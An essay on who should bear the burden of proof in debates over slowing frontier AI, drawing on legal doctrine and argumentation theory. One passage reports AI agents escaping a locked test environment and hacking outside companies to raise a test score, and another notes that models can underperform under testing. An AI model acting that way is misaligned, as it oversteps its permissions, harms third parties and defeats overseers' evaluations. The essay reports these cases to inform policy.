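# Who should bear the burden of proof in debates over accelerating AI

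## What a burden of proof is and why it matters for the pace of AI

A burden of proof is a rule about who has to show what in a dispute, and who loses if nobody does. The term comes from law. New York Courts' *What is burden of proof?* gives the Black's Law Dictionary definition, in which the burden is first a party's duty to prove a disputed assertion. It also determines which side loses "when there is no evidence on a question", or when the answer is too hard to find. This second function matters most for artificial intelligence, because companies keep building more capable systems while the evidence on how dangerous they are is incomplete, and somebody has to decide what to do in the meantime.

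Suppose two members of a government committee have to decide whether a company may train a larger AI model than any before it. They have read the same studies and agree that the studies do not settle whether the model would be dangerous. One concludes that the training should go ahead because nobody has shown that the model is dangerous, and the other concludes that it should wait because nobody has shown that it is safe. Another summary of the evidence would not help them, because they already agree about the evidence. They disagree about the *default*, meaning what should happen when neither danger nor safety has been shown. Inconclusive evidence supports neither conclusion without a default, and it is easy to assume one without noticing.

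Real governments are in roughly this position. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment written by more than 100 experts that began at the request of governments, calls it the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act early may lock in measures that do not work, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Each committee member's approach already exists in some risk management schemes. According to the 2025 edition of the report, some schemes trigger safeguards when new evidence of risk turns up, while others require developers to provide evidence of safety before they release a model.

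The dispute became unusually public in September 2026, when Dario Amodei argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly. Amodei runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, and the heads of rival companies publicly agreed with him. A day later, President Trump played down the need for checks (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). He wanted to keep the American lead over China, because "whoever wins with AI wins". Some of this is a disagreement about facts, since Trump also said that critics were raising things that won't happen. But he conceded that some regulation was needed and named no specific rules, so development continues until somebody makes a case he accepts.

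### Four questions inside one

"Who bears the burden?" combines four questions: who must bring evidence, to whom, how strong it must be, and what happens if nobody brings it. The entry *Burden of Proof* in Merriam-Webster's Dictionary of Law (1996) notes that people use the phrase for any of several distinct things, and the law article *Burdens of Production* (2022) repeats lawyers' long-standing complaint about its "distressing ambiguity".

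The *burden of production* is the duty to present enough evidence for a decider to consider a question. For example, a researcher who wants a regulator to investigate a model for bioweapons risk might have to produce a test in which the model gave usable laboratory instructions. The *burden of persuasion* is the risk of losing if the decider is still unconvinced at the end. If a developer carries this burden and the regulator is still undecided after reading all the evidence, the developer loses and cannot release the model.

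One party can carry the first burden and its opponent the second. The legal textbook summary *§ 4.05 Key Points* gives the example that in some jurisdictions the accused must first produce some evidence of self-defence, and the prosecution must then disprove self-defence. An AI rule could work the same way. Outside researchers would first have to produce a credible sign of danger, and the developer would then have to persuade the regulator that the danger is not real. Under such a rule, two people who disagree about whether the burden is on the critics or the developers could both be right, because they would be referring to different burdens.

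The question of who judges the evidence gets less attention than it should. A court has a judge or jury, but frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the moment, often has nobody in that role. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, which are documents setting out how they plan to manage risk as their models improve. The 2026 safety report found that outside assessments of whether companies comply were limited, and that no standardised external audits existed. A developer working only under its own framework therefore judges its own evidence. Ramakrishnan (2026), writing in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, wants government institutions or credibly neutral experts to check, before any harm occurs, that developers are investigating and reducing the risks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* raises the same issue for a pause in development, stating that a credible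 pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates.

The *standard of proof* is how strongly the evidence must convince the decider. The encyclopedia entry *Burden of Proof* contrasts two familiar legal standards. In most American civil cases the plaintiff needs a "preponderance of evidence", roughly more likely than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. A regulator could likewise accept "more likely safe than not" for an AI homework tutor but require near-certainty for a system that controls laboratory equipment.

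The standard of proof can decide the dispute by itself. According to the 2026 safety report, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours. A rule that developers must prove safety beyond a reasonable doubt therefore comes close to a ban, whatever its supporters intend. Conversely, if critics must prove that an unbuilt model will cause a catastrophe, the rule amounts to permission because they will always fail. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) worry about the second case in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They argue that holding regulation to too high an evidentiary standard leads to the systematic neglect of certain risks, and that calls for "evidence-based policy" served to delay action on tobacco and fossil fuels.

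In the committee's case, the default could be that training continues or that it waits, but there are choices in between. Training could continue under outside monitoring, for instance, or the company could release the finished model to a few hundred vetted users. People often confuse a default with a *presumption*, which is something deciders take as true until somebody brings enough evidence against it. A regulator could presume, for example, that any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power has dangerous capabilities. A presumption about the facts does not determine the default action, so the same regulator could still allow the developer to study such a model in a sealed laboratory.

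### Two meanings of "accelerating AI"

An *acceleration policy* is a choice to build more capable AI as fast as possible, or to remove limits on doing so. Others can ask whoever adopts the policy to justify it.

*AI-driven acceleration* is AI progress that speeds up because AI systems do more of the research. In its strong form, called recursive self-improvement, an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. Whether this is happening, and how fast, are factual questions, but the answers depend partly on how much research companies choose to hand over to their systems.

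A person can favour acceleration in the first sense and fear it in the second. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, claims that this describes many people now asking for restraint. He writes that most signers of a July 2026 statement by frontier AI employees want AI to advance at least as fast as their opponents want it to, and want to avoid only a far more extreme speed-up. This is why the word used is *pacing*, which means deliberately limiting the speed of frontier development without stopping it. Amodei says explicitly that pacing does not mean halting model training. *Should we pace AI self-improvement*, from the economics blog Noahpinion, calls the use of AI to design better AI the biggest question facing the pacing debate.

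AI-driven acceleration matters to the policy dispute because it changes the consequences of choosing a default. Major laws typically take years to draft and implement, while the best systems improve from month to month. If progress speeds up further, a rule of "carry on until somebody shows harm" leaves less time for anyone to show it, and the systems are more powerful by the time they do. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the employees' statement with 1,171 signatories, expresses this fear that capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to understand or control the systems.

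Opponents of a slowdown can start from the same fact. If progress compounds, a company or country that slows down alone falls behind faster and may never catch up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* describes the resulting bind, in which everyone may be safer if all slow together, but whoever slows alone risks commercial and strategic defeat. So evidence of AI-driven acceleration makes choosing the wrong default more harmful, whether that default is to slow down or to continue, but does not by itself favour either side.

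### Three claims that need separate burdens

*Burdens of Production* quotes the legal writer Otis Fisk, who observed in 1927 that the law first fixes what must be proved and then who must prove it. People arguing about AI often skip the first step. They use "AI risk" for at least three different claims, and evidence that settles one may be of very little help in settling the others.

The claim that AI could be dangerous in principle is weak in the sense that a single good example can establish it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Anyone who accepts that account will find it hard to maintain that AI systems only do what their makers intend. But a regulator can't tell from this incident whether another company's model, with other safeguards,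 is fit for release.

By contrast, the claim that a system is safe covers everything the system might do in a given use, so one bad failure refutes it and no number of passed tests quite proves it. The 2026 safety report also describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before release do not reliably predict behaviour afterwards, and notes that models can underperform in tests compared with other settings. A developer can still build a reasonable case that a system is acceptably safe for a stated purpose, but that case will apply only to that system and purpose.

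The claim that a policy beats the alternatives depends on things we can't learn by testing a model, such as what competitors would do, what benefits people would lose by waiting, and whether anyone would use the extra time well. Anthropic's staff think an effective slowdown would probably be good, but that one which merely let the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. These views are consistent because the second is only about a particular way of slowing down.

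Going at full speed is also a policy, and it needs the same comparison. Trump's claim that winning the race would help address the risks is of this third kind, and it is fairly ambitious.

Much of the confusion comes from switching between the three. An advocate of slowing down proves that AI could be dangerous, then treats the case for a particular treaty as complete. An opponent correctly points out that nobody has shown the treaty would work, then treats current systems as safe. Even careful insiders combine the claims. Sloan (2026), in *Pacing consensus*, quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who believes that no lab has solved alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend) and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. Someone could accept his view of the state of alignment research and still disagree about which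 speed is responsible given that state.

Once these claims are separated, each can have its own burden of proof. Critics might have to produce evidence that a type of danger is real, developers might have to persuade a regulator that a given system avoids it, and anyone proposing a rule might have to show that it improves on the present one. The position of David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, makes sense only if the claims are separated. Constantin (2026) reports in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* that Sacks tells the companies to slow down, but wants product liability to discipline them and rejects an approval regime. Under liability, a company doesn't have to persuade anyone before release, and a court considers the evidence after someone has been harmed.

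### Who holds which evidence

Developers hold most of the evidence about their AI systems. They know what data went into a model, what safety problems arose during its development and how it performed on internal tests, but they never disclose much of this. Leading companies also have internal systems more capable than the ones they offer to the public. Outsiders cannot easily repeat the work, because building a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The gap between what developers and outsiders know is especially wide on how much AI speeds up AI development. Anthropic's staff say that public benchmarks cannot show this and that measuring it takes "direct evidence from within AI companies". The companies have legitimate reasons for some of the secrecy, including security, but they also have a financial interest in one side of the debate.

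Those who want a slowdown used to be mainly outsiders. They could cite published research, recorded incidents and experiments on publicly available models, but they had to infer the rest. Now company founders and chief scientists also sign statements calling for one. An insider's warning carries information that an outsider's does not, but a signature is much weaker evidence than the test results behind it, and a rival or a regulator cannot check it.

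Governments can legally demand evidence, but what they learn depends on what the law requires companies to report. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* examines the European Union's rules in light of OpenAI's July incident and finds that key limitations in the reporting duty could let similar incidents go unreported.

Outside evaluators are organisations, such as the research group METR, that test AI systems and investigate incidents. They have the expertise, but they see only what a developer lets them see. Amodei proposes giving embedded evaluators the kind of access employees have, so that they can examine training processes as well as finished models. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that this would mean offices, access badges and company laptops, and that OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators could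 check a developer's claims about its own systems, but they would have no special insight into whether a national slowdown is good policy.

The public sees what AI systems do in workplaces, schools and homes, though the evidence is scattered and often arrives late. Many of the possible harms would fall on people who neither built the system nor chose to use it. The public is also the main source on how much risk people are willing to accept and in return for what, which cannot be determined in a laboratory.

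The evidence each side holds can change, and it depends partly on the default. If training continues by default, a developer gains little by publishing a worrying result. If training stops by default, the developer has a strong reason to produce reassuring evidence, and its critics have less reason to look for proof of harm. Casper and his co-authors therefore want regulation to aim first at helping people identify, study and deliberate about AI risks. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly asks policymakers to set up reporting by frontier developers that generates evidence others can use.

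## Who has to argue in an ordinary debate

People arguing about AI in newspapers or over dinner have no judge, but they still tell each other that "the burden of proof is on you". Philosophers have proposed several rules for deciding who has the burden. To compare the rules, imagine an optimist who says "advanced AI will be safe", a pessimist who says "advanced AI will be catastrophic", and an agnostic who says "we do not know, so carry on".

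### Whoever asserts must prove

The simplest rule puts the burden on whoever makes a claim. Godden and Walton (2007), in *A Theory of Presumption for Everyday Argumentation*, report the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's view that this rule goes back to Roman law, where the side making an allegation had to prove it. Most people seem to accept a similar rule. Dare and Kingsbury (2008), in *Putting the Burden of Proof in Its Place*, cite experiments in which people tended to think that whoever started an argument had the burden.

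The rule works fairly well for the optimist and the pessimist. Both must give reasons, and neither wins just because the other has none. The rule is harder to apply to the agnostic, who says, "We do not know, so carry on." The first part is a claim that is easy to support. The second part is advice, and ignorance supports it no better than it would support "so stop." Yet because the agnostic seems to have asserted nothing about AI, they can ask everyone else for proof without offering any.

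The rule's result can also depend on accidents of timing. Suppose a company announces a training run and a critic then calls it dangerous. Cronkhite, a theorist whom Godden and Walton discuss, gives the presumption to whichever position somebody attacks first, so the critic would have to prove her case. If she had published a call for a moratorium a week earlier and the company had attacked it, the company would have to prove its case. The order of publication is a poor reason for regulating a technology one way or the other.

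We prove negatives all the time, but people who would rather not carry the burden of proof often reply that "you cannot prove a negative". A developer might say, for example, that nobody can prove a model will never do serious harm. Aijaz, McKeown-Green and Webster (2012), in *Burdens of Proof and the Case for Unevenness*, use the extinction of dinosaurs as an example of a negative we can prove. We can be confident that there are no living dinosaurs (leaving birds aside) because somebody would have noticed them by now. *There is More to an Argumentum Ad Ignorantiam than Epistemic Considerations* states the usual principle behind such arguments, the "epistemic closure principle", on which failing to find something counts against its existence if we would have known about it had it been there.

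A lack of recorded harm is therefore better evidence of safety when someone has looked properly for harm. Tuzet (2015) distinguishes not knowing whether there are footsteps in the snow from knowing that there are none. If skilled evaluators with full access spend two months trying to get a model to help with a bioweapon, and fail, their failure is evidence that the model can't. If nobody has tested the model, the lack of recorded harm is much weaker evidence. Even a good search leaves some doubt, since models can behave differently under test. That doubt is a reason to ask for better tests and a sensible standard of proof, but it doesn't excuse the developer from giving any evidence.

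If negative claims needed no proof, neither the optimist nor the pessimist would have to argue their case, because each position involves a negative claim. "Advanced AI will be safe" means that it will not cause a catastrophe, and "advanced AI will be catastrophic" implies that no safeguard will work in time.

### Which status quo?

The archbishop Richard Whately discussed which side starts with the advantage in *Elements of Rhetoric* (1828), in a passage added to the third edition in 1830. He defined a presumption as "such a pre-occupation of the ground" that a claim stands until somebody brings a sufficient reason against it. He was clear that a presumption has nothing to do with probability. We presume an accused man innocent without thinking that most accused men are.

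Whately compared a debater who has the presumption to troops in a fortress, who may be strong enough to hold it but still lose if they march out to fight in the open. Someone facing an unsupported accusation should likewise deny it and ask for proof. If he instead gathers all the evidence he can find for his innocence, it may look weak and make people suspicious.

He thought existing institutions have this advantage because "a change is not a good in itself". Anyone who wants a change must show that the present arrangement has faults and that a better one is possible. This seems to help the agnostic, who only wants to carry on as before.

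But the status quo in AI can mean either the present level of AI or the present rate of progress. Similarly, keeping a growing city as it is could mean staying at a million residents or continuing to build ten thousand homes a year. If the status quo is the present level, advanced AI is the change, and its builders must justify it. If it is the present rate, a slowdown is the change, and its supporters must justify that. Both sides can therefore use Whately's rule, and each can sincerely believe that it is defending things as they are.

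AI-driven acceleration complicates this, because the rate of progress rises if the present rules stay the same. Somebody who wanted to keep the present *rate* would have to support pacing.

Opponents of a slowdown can also use Whately's idea that one presumption can cancel another. In his example, a reformer who wants to remove a restriction faces the presumption against change, but can answer that "every Restriction is in itself an evil", so its defenders must show that it prevents a greater one. Freezing AI at its present level would require restrictions. Whately also presumed every book harmless until somebody proved something against it, and a developer could argue that a model is like a book. A critic will answer that it is more like an untested medicine. Whately offers no method for choosing between these comparisons. Godden and Walton complain that he relies on common sense both to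 find presumptions and to decide which is stronger, but the two sides in this debate don't share the same common sense.

His treatment of experts has the same difficulty. In a passage that Godden and Walton quote, he presumes in favour of the most eminent people in a field, then presumes against them because they favour whatever increases their own superiority. He thought the second presumption was often as strong as the first. A chief scientist's title therefore adds little weight to his claim that his company's AI will be safe. One who says it may be catastrophic seems to be speaking against his own interest, although calling the product dangerous also makes it sound powerful.

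One of Whately's remarks suggests a limit to the whole approach. He says that in a dispute between an Anglican and a Presbyterian, the presumption lies on a different side for each, since neither should leave his church without a reason. This is sensible when each can follow his own practice without affecting the other. But a country that keeps building more powerful AI may expose its neighbours to the risks, and a country that stops may deprive them of the benefits, so it is not enough for each country to presume in favour of what it already does.

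### Burdens that move during a conversation

The philosopher Douglas Walton paid more attention to what happens after an argument starts. Walton and Macagno (2010), in *Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation*, distinguish the global burden, what someone must show by the end to win, from the local burdens attached to each claim along the way. They borrow an example from the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore, in which A wants M to invest in a property and B is against it. M will invest only if he learns that it is profitable, so if he is still unsure at the end, he keeps his money. A therefore has the global burden.

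Walton and Macagno then continue the conversation. A cites a town planner who expects property values to rise, B points out that the planner is A's brother-in-law, and A replies that many other experts agree. The local burden passes back and forth, but the global burden stays with A.

A debate about AI can go the same way. A developer tells a minister that tests show a model is safe, and a critic objects that the developer ran the tests itself. The developer then produces a report from outside evaluators. Now the critic has to find something wrong with the report or drop the objection. But she can lose this exchange without losing the argument, because the minister might still be unsure. What happens then depends on the global burden.

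In Wigmore's example, A clearly has the global burden because M won't invest while undecided. When the rules allow AI training, an undecided minister does nothing and training continues, so the critic is in A's position. If the rules required a licence, the developer would lose if the minister did nothing. We can therefore tell from the existing rules who has the global burden today, but people arguing about what the rules should be can't settle their argument by pointing to the existing ones.

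Walton also described presumption as a move in a conversation, somewhere between asserting something and merely supposing it. One person puts a claim forward, and unless the other rejects it immediately, both must treat it as accepted until somebody gives a good reason to drop it. This lets a discussion proceed when nobody can prove much. Godden and Walton point out that it also creates an odd incentive. A presumption needs as little support from its proponent as a supposition but is as useful in an argument as an assertion, so clever debaters would presume everything they could, and clever opponents would reject it all.

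The agnostic benefits because listeners are likely to argue about "we do not know" and let "carry on" pass. Listeners can object that carrying on is a proposal like any other. On Walton and Macagno's account, nobody has a burden at the start of a discussion about what to do, but anyone who makes a proposal should then be ready to defend it, whether the proposal is to carry on or to pause.

### Arguing from ignorance

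Richard Gaskins's 1992 book, *Burdens of Proof in Modern Discourse*, is about the agnostic's style of reasoning. Garver's (1994) review, which has the same title, quotes Gaskins's summary of an increasingly common kind of public argument: "I am right, because you cannot prove that I am wrong". The textbook chapter *The Burden of Proof and Arguments from Ignorance* gives a simple example, in which the maker of a pesticide called NoMoreBugs says that it is safe because nobody has evidence that it isn't, and that the company will go on selling it.

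The optimist makes the same mistake if he says that AI will be safe because nobody has proved otherwise, and so does the pessimist if he says that it will be catastrophic because nobody has shown how to control it. The agnostic is more careful, since he admits he doesn't know and draws only a practical conclusion, but Gaskins's examples show why that isn't enough. Both start from the premise that nobody knows for sure when life begins, but one concludes that we should protect it from conception and the other that we should let people decide for themselves. The premise can't support one conclusion over the other. The same is true of the inconclusive studies from which the two committee members drew opposite conclusions.

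Gaskins thought that these tactics were making public argument worse. Klass and Faigenbaum's *The Enlightenment of Dialectics* (1994) quotes his complaint that contemporary tribunals "appear to sharpen existing divisions" instead of resolving conflicts peacefully. The legal scholar Ronald Allen disagreed about the courts. According to Walton and Macagno, he replied that litigation is about reaching decisions without certain knowledge, and that arguments from ignorance are legitimate there because everybody knows the standards of proof in advance. Courts also create some of their own ignorance. In a passage quoted in *You Prove It! Why Should I?* (1994), Gaskins explains that they deliberately exclude things like third-hand accounts, and that burdens of proof compensate for these exclusions.

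Allen's defence seems right for a courtroom, but it doesn't help two people arguing about AI on television, who haven't agreed on a standard and may each be using a different one. Gaskins believed that burden-shifting works best when nobody draws attention to it. Garver is less sure, and suggests that people may find it easier to negotiate over procedures than over rights. If he is right, the remedy is for each side to say openly which default it is proposing and why.

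### Whether we need burdens at all

Perhaps it would be simpler to drop the burden of proof from ordinary debate. In 2007 Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford accused argument theorists of a "hasty transference" of legal concepts into everyday conversation, a charge that Walton and Macagno set out to answer. A court must reach a verdict, so it needs a threshold that the evidence must meet. People discussing whether AI will be catastrophic often just want to know how strongly to believe it. Each starts with a *prior*, the probability they give the claim before weighing the evidence in question, and then raises or lowers it in light of that evidence. If one person goes from 5% to 10% and another from 50% to 40%, nobody has won or lost, and it is hard to see what a burden of proof would add. According to Aijaz and colleagues, Hahn and Oaksford would conclude that there can be no burden of proof without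 a standard of proof.

The optimist and the pessimist are both wrong to speak as though the only options were certain safety and certain disaster. Most reasonable views lie somewhere in between.

Some people who debate an AI pause online conclude from the same thought that debaters should state their own priors and explain where they came from, instead of telling others that they have the burden of proof. Assigning a burden tends to stop the conversation, because it implies that one side doesn't have to argue. It also hides what each side is comparing AI to. Somebody who treats AI as one more new technology will start from a very different prior than somebody who compares it to a meteor heading for Earth, and they would do better to argue about which comparison is right. An opponent can reply that his prior is different, but others can then ask for his reasons too.

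This seems correct as advice about what to believe, but it isn't enough when somebody has to act. A minister can believe for years that there is a 10% chance of disaster, but on the day a company plans to start a training run, the run either starts or doesn't. Attaching conditions or asking for more time is also a decision. Her estimate isn't enough to determine what she should do, since another minister with the same estimate might choose differently because he thinks waiting would do more harm.

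Edna Ullmann-Margalit's "On Presumption" (1983), as Godden and Walton explain it, describes presumption rules as being for people who have to proceed even though they lack the information to form a judgement or have conflicting information. Under such a rule, given some fact P, one should proceed as if Q were true until there is evidence against Q. Suppose a babysitter finds an unlabelled bottle in a garage. She follows the rule that such bottles should be treated as poisonous and keeps it away from the child, though she needn't believe that it *is* poison, and it may well be water. Ullmann-Margalit's rules are "concerned not so much with ascertaining the facts as with proceeding on them". A neighbour who hears the story later has nothing to decide and can leave the question open.

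Ullmann-Margalit also saw that needing to decide doesn't settle which answer to choose. A rule that favours one answer needs its own justification, which may be epistemic, moral or procedural. The babysitter's rule is easy to justify because keeping water away from a child for an afternoon does almost no harm. The agnostic needs a justification too, and not knowing the answer isn't one. He could say that most feared technologies turned out well, that people have a right to do research, or that only a legislature may impose limits and it has not done so. These would count as justifications, but his opponents could dispute each of them.

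### Burdens on belief and burdens on action

Dare and Kingsbury give the clearest account of when it is fair to ask more of one side. They argue that in discussions that aim at the truth, the burden of proof is usually "on all of us alike". As a warning, they cite the theory that a bacterium causes stomach ulcers, on which they think doctors put too heavy a burden. Doctors in the early 1980s blamed excess acid, and when Barry Marshall and Robin Warren began reporting evidence for the bacterium in 1983, their colleagues dismissed it. An Australian conference rejected Marshall's study, one of only eight it turned down out of 67 submissions. A controlled trial demonstrated the bacterium's role in 1988, but the American National Institutes of Health did not endorse antibiotics as the default treatment until 1994.

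They add that an established theory may still need less defence today, because its supporters have already done the work and can point to it. Neither "advanced AI will be safe" nor "advanced AI will be catastrophic" has that kind of record, since those systems don't exist yet.

Dare and Kingsbury argue that unequal burdens are fair when we care about something more than the truth. Suppose a handyman's ladder is too short to clean the gutters, and the householder offers him another. He can reasonably want an assurance that it is safe before he climbs it because, as they put it, "better a hundred gutters go uncleaned than one gutter-cleaner falls". It isn't enough for the householder to reply that nobody has proved the ladder unsafe.

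They also allow unequal burdens that help people find the truth. Taxpayers usually have to prove their own income, because they have the records. Used-car buyers usually have to check for faults themselves, even though the seller knows the car better, because the seller has a motive to keep quiet. AI developers have both the records and a motive to keep quiet, so there is reason to demand evidence from them and to have outsiders check as well. But a car buyer can bring a mechanic or refuse to buy, while most people affected by a frontier model can't have it inspected or opt out of its effects.

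Aijaz and colleagues accept much of this but think it confuses the burden to *have* enough evidence for a view with the burden to *provide* it to others. The burden to provide evidence can be unequal even among people who only want the truth, because dividing it unequally saves time. If somebody claims that the Crimean War was faked, asking for his reasons is quicker than starting by refuting him. The burden to have evidence is unequal only when the discussion serves some further purpose, such as deciding what to do, and one mistake would be worse than the other. They contrast the ladder case with that of a driver who is late for an appointment and reaches a fork in the road. Turning left wrongly is as bad as turning right wrongly, so he needs no more evidence for one than for the other.

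This leaves a burden on belief and a burden on action, which people arguing about AI regularly confuse. The burden on belief is to have evidence in proportion to one's confidence, and it applies to optimists and pessimists alike. The burden on action determines what to do while the evidence is inadequate, and placing it on one side requires a reason.

One kind of reason concerns the consequences of being wrong. Supporters of a slowdown think advanced AI is like the ladder, because waiting would mean some delay and going ahead could kill a great many people. Someone who expects a rival country to win the race doesn't accept the comparison. In his view, the handyman is on the roof of a burning house and the untested ladder is the way down. To resolve this, they have to compare how much harm each mistake would do, because pointing out that the other side has proved nothing won't settle it.

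The other kind of reason is rights. Criminal courts presume innocence to protect the liberty of the accused, even though this means acquitting some guilty people. An AI company could claim a similar protection for its freedom to do research. But the handyman was deciding whether to risk his own safety, and Dare and Kingsbury's precautionary principle puts the burden on views that, if relied on, would put *other people* at risk. Those people could claim a right not to be put at risk without their consent, and a company that wanted to continue would have to answer them.

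## How courts assign, presume and shift burdens

A court has to give a judgment even when the evidence is poor, so it needs rules for who must bring evidence, when the other side must answer, and who loses if the judge or jury is still unsure. People on both sides of the AI debate borrow these rules, and some have now taken the debate to court.

### How a civil case runs

Suppose a homeowner sues the maker of an AI-controlled heating system, which she says started a fire in her kitchen. In an American court, she begins by filing a complaint, which requires no evidence. If the company asks the judge to dismiss the case, the judge assumes her allegations are true and considers only whether the law would give her a remedy. Each side can then demand documents from the other, which helps her a great deal because the company has the system's logs.

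At trial she first has the burden of production, which means she must present enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that the system caused the fire. If she can only testify that she never trusted the system, the judge ends the case before the jury considers it. Testimony from a fire investigator that the fire began in the control unit would probably be enough.

The company usually doesn't have to present its own evidence. It can stay silent and hope the jury disbelieves the investigator. The duty to produce evidence passes to the company only if her evidence is so strong that no reasonable jury could reject it, or if a presumption applies in her favor. The company will then lose unless it responds. If one of its engineers testifies that the control unit was switched off that day, the jury has to weigh the two accounts.

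The homeowner has had the burden of persuasion all along. She has to convince the jury that her account is more likely true than not, so she loses if the jury finds the two accounts equally likely. The company may also have a burden of persuasion on a different question. If it argues that she caused the fire by disabling a safety switch, it generally has to prove that.

### Why one side gets the burden

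The usual reason for putting the burden on the homeowner is that she wants the court to change the status quo by making the company pay her. But courts also consider who holds the evidence. A borrower who says he repaid a loan generally has to prove it, since he should have a receipt. Sometimes courts go by what is more probable, so they presume that a properly posted letter arrived, because most letters do. They may also consider fairness and policy, for example when a law exists to protect people who would struggle to prove their case.

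These reasons can conflict, as they did in a dispute over the schooling of Brian Schaffer, a disabled boy in Maryland. American schools must write an individual education plan for each disabled child, and parents who think the plan is inadequate can ask for a hearing, as Brian's did. The law didn't specify who had the burden of persuasion. The administrative judge found the evidence close, put the burden on the parents and ruled for the school district. A federal court then changed the outcome by telling him that the burden belonged to the district. Quimbee's *Schaffer v. Weast* recounts that he reconsidered and ruled for the parents, emphasising that the evidence was truly balanced.

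The Supreme Court put the burden back on the parents in 2005, by six votes to two. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor (2005), in *Schaffer v. Weast*, wrote for the majority that the burden belongs, as it usually does, on the party seeking relief. She added, in a passage that Education Week's *The Supreme Court and the IDEA* (2005) reprints, that a school district would have the burden if it were the one challenging a plan.

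According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Burden of Proof Is Put on Parents*, the dissenters reasoned that because the law requires schools to provide a suitable education, schools should have to prove that they are providing it. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg also thought that the district was much better placed to show that its plan was adequate than the parents were to show that it wasn't. Justice Stephen Breyer would have let each state choose its own rule.

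O'Connor accepted that schools have an advantage in information and expertise, but said Congress had already addressed it by giving parents the right to see the school's records and to get an independent evaluation of their child. She therefore treated disclosure as an alternative to moving the burden. She also refused to assume that every plan was invalid until a school proved otherwise.

The majority's rule that the party seeking relief bears the burden of proof doesn't help much with AI, because which party that is depends on the existing law. Today, critics who sue to stop a training run are seeking relief, but under a licensing law the developer would be seeking it.

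Ginsburg's argument that the burden should fall on the party better placed to prove the case applies strongly to AI developers, who hold most of the evidence about their own systems. O'Connor's answer could apply too if outsiders had a right to see internal test results and bring in their own experts. They mostly have no such right today, so her reason for leaving the burden on the challenger is weaker for AI than it was for schools. The dissenters' other argument depends on the schools' duty to educate Brian, and the two sides in the AI debate disagree about what developers owe the public.

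In his concurrence in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), Justice John Paul Stevens observed that no single principle settles who bears the burden of proof in every case. He was right, and people who say the burden "naturally" falls on one side of the AI debate have usually picked one reason for assigning it and ignored the others.

### Presumptions that vanish and presumptions that shift the burden

A presumption can move a burden during a case, though lawyers have long disagreed about which burden it moves. Suppose a tenant proves that he posted a letter to his landlord, and the court presumes it arrived. The landlord then testifies that it never came.

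James Bradley Thayer, a nineteenth-century Harvard law professor, thought the presumption should now disappear because its only purpose was to make the landlord produce some evidence, which the landlord has done. Lawyers call this the "bursting bubble" theory. The tenant still has to persuade the jury that the letter arrived, though he can point out that mailed letters usually do.

Edmund Morgan, who taught at Harvard a generation later, thought this made presumptions too weak. A good reason to presume that letters arrive is still a good reason after a landlord with a motive to lie denies receiving one. Morgan thought the burden of persuasion itself should shift, so that the landlord would have to convince the jury that the letter never came.

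American lawmakers argued over the same choice when they wrote the Federal Rules of Evidence. The Supreme Court proposed Morgan's view, the House of Representatives wanted something in between, and the Senate's version, close to Thayer's, became law in 1975. *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* requires the party facing a presumption to produce evidence to rebut it, but the presumption "does not shift the burden of persuasion". According to the textbook section *Federal Rule 301*, that evidence is enough if a reasonable jury could find from it that the presumed fact is false. Congress can still choose Morgan's approach for a particular law.

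Suppose a law presumes that an AI model is unsafe to release if it scores above 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge, and a regulator who wants to block a release must go to court. If a developer's new model scores 70%, the court presumes that it is unsafe and the developer has to respond.

The developer brings one favourable test. Outside experts spent two weeks trying to get the model, with its safeguards on, to help them make a pathogen, and failed. The regulator objects that real attackers would have more time. The judge thinks both points are reasonable and can't decide whether the model is safe.

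On Thayer's view, the test removes the presumption if a reasonable judge could conclude from it that the model is safe. The regulator can still use the 70% score as evidence, but has to persuade the judge that the model is unsafe. Because the judge is undecided, the regulator loses and the developer can release the model. On Morgan's view, the developer has to persuade the judge that the model is safe, and loses because the judge is undecided.

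| What happens in court | Thayer | Morgan |
|---|---|---|
| The developer brings no evidence | Release blocked | Release blocked |
| The judge concludes that the model is unsafe | Release blocked | Release blocked |
| The judge concludes that the model is safe | Release allowed | Release allowed |
| The judge is undecided after the favourable test | Release allowed | Release blocked |

The two views lead to different rulings only when the judge is undecided, but with frontier AI that could happen often. They also give the developer different incentives. Under Thayer's rule, it could run ten tests and present only the most reassuring one. Morgan's rule gives it a reason to present more evidence, but still no reason to volunteer a bad result. Either rule would therefore work better with a duty to disclose all ten results.

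Thayer's approach seems reasonable if the score is a rough screen that catches many harmless models. Morgan's makes more sense if lawmakers chose the presumption because a wrongly released model could do irreversible harm. Lawmakers who want Morgan's approach in American federal courts would need to write it into the law, because those courts would normally apply Thayer's to a law that just said "presumed unsafe".

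### The European Union's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* updates the rules on compensation for defective products and treats software, including AI, as a product. Injured people don't have to show that the manufacturer was careless, but under Article 10 they still have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. CMS, a law firm, reports that many respondents to the consultation on the directive saw this burden as an obstacle. This can be hard to prove for something as complex as software.

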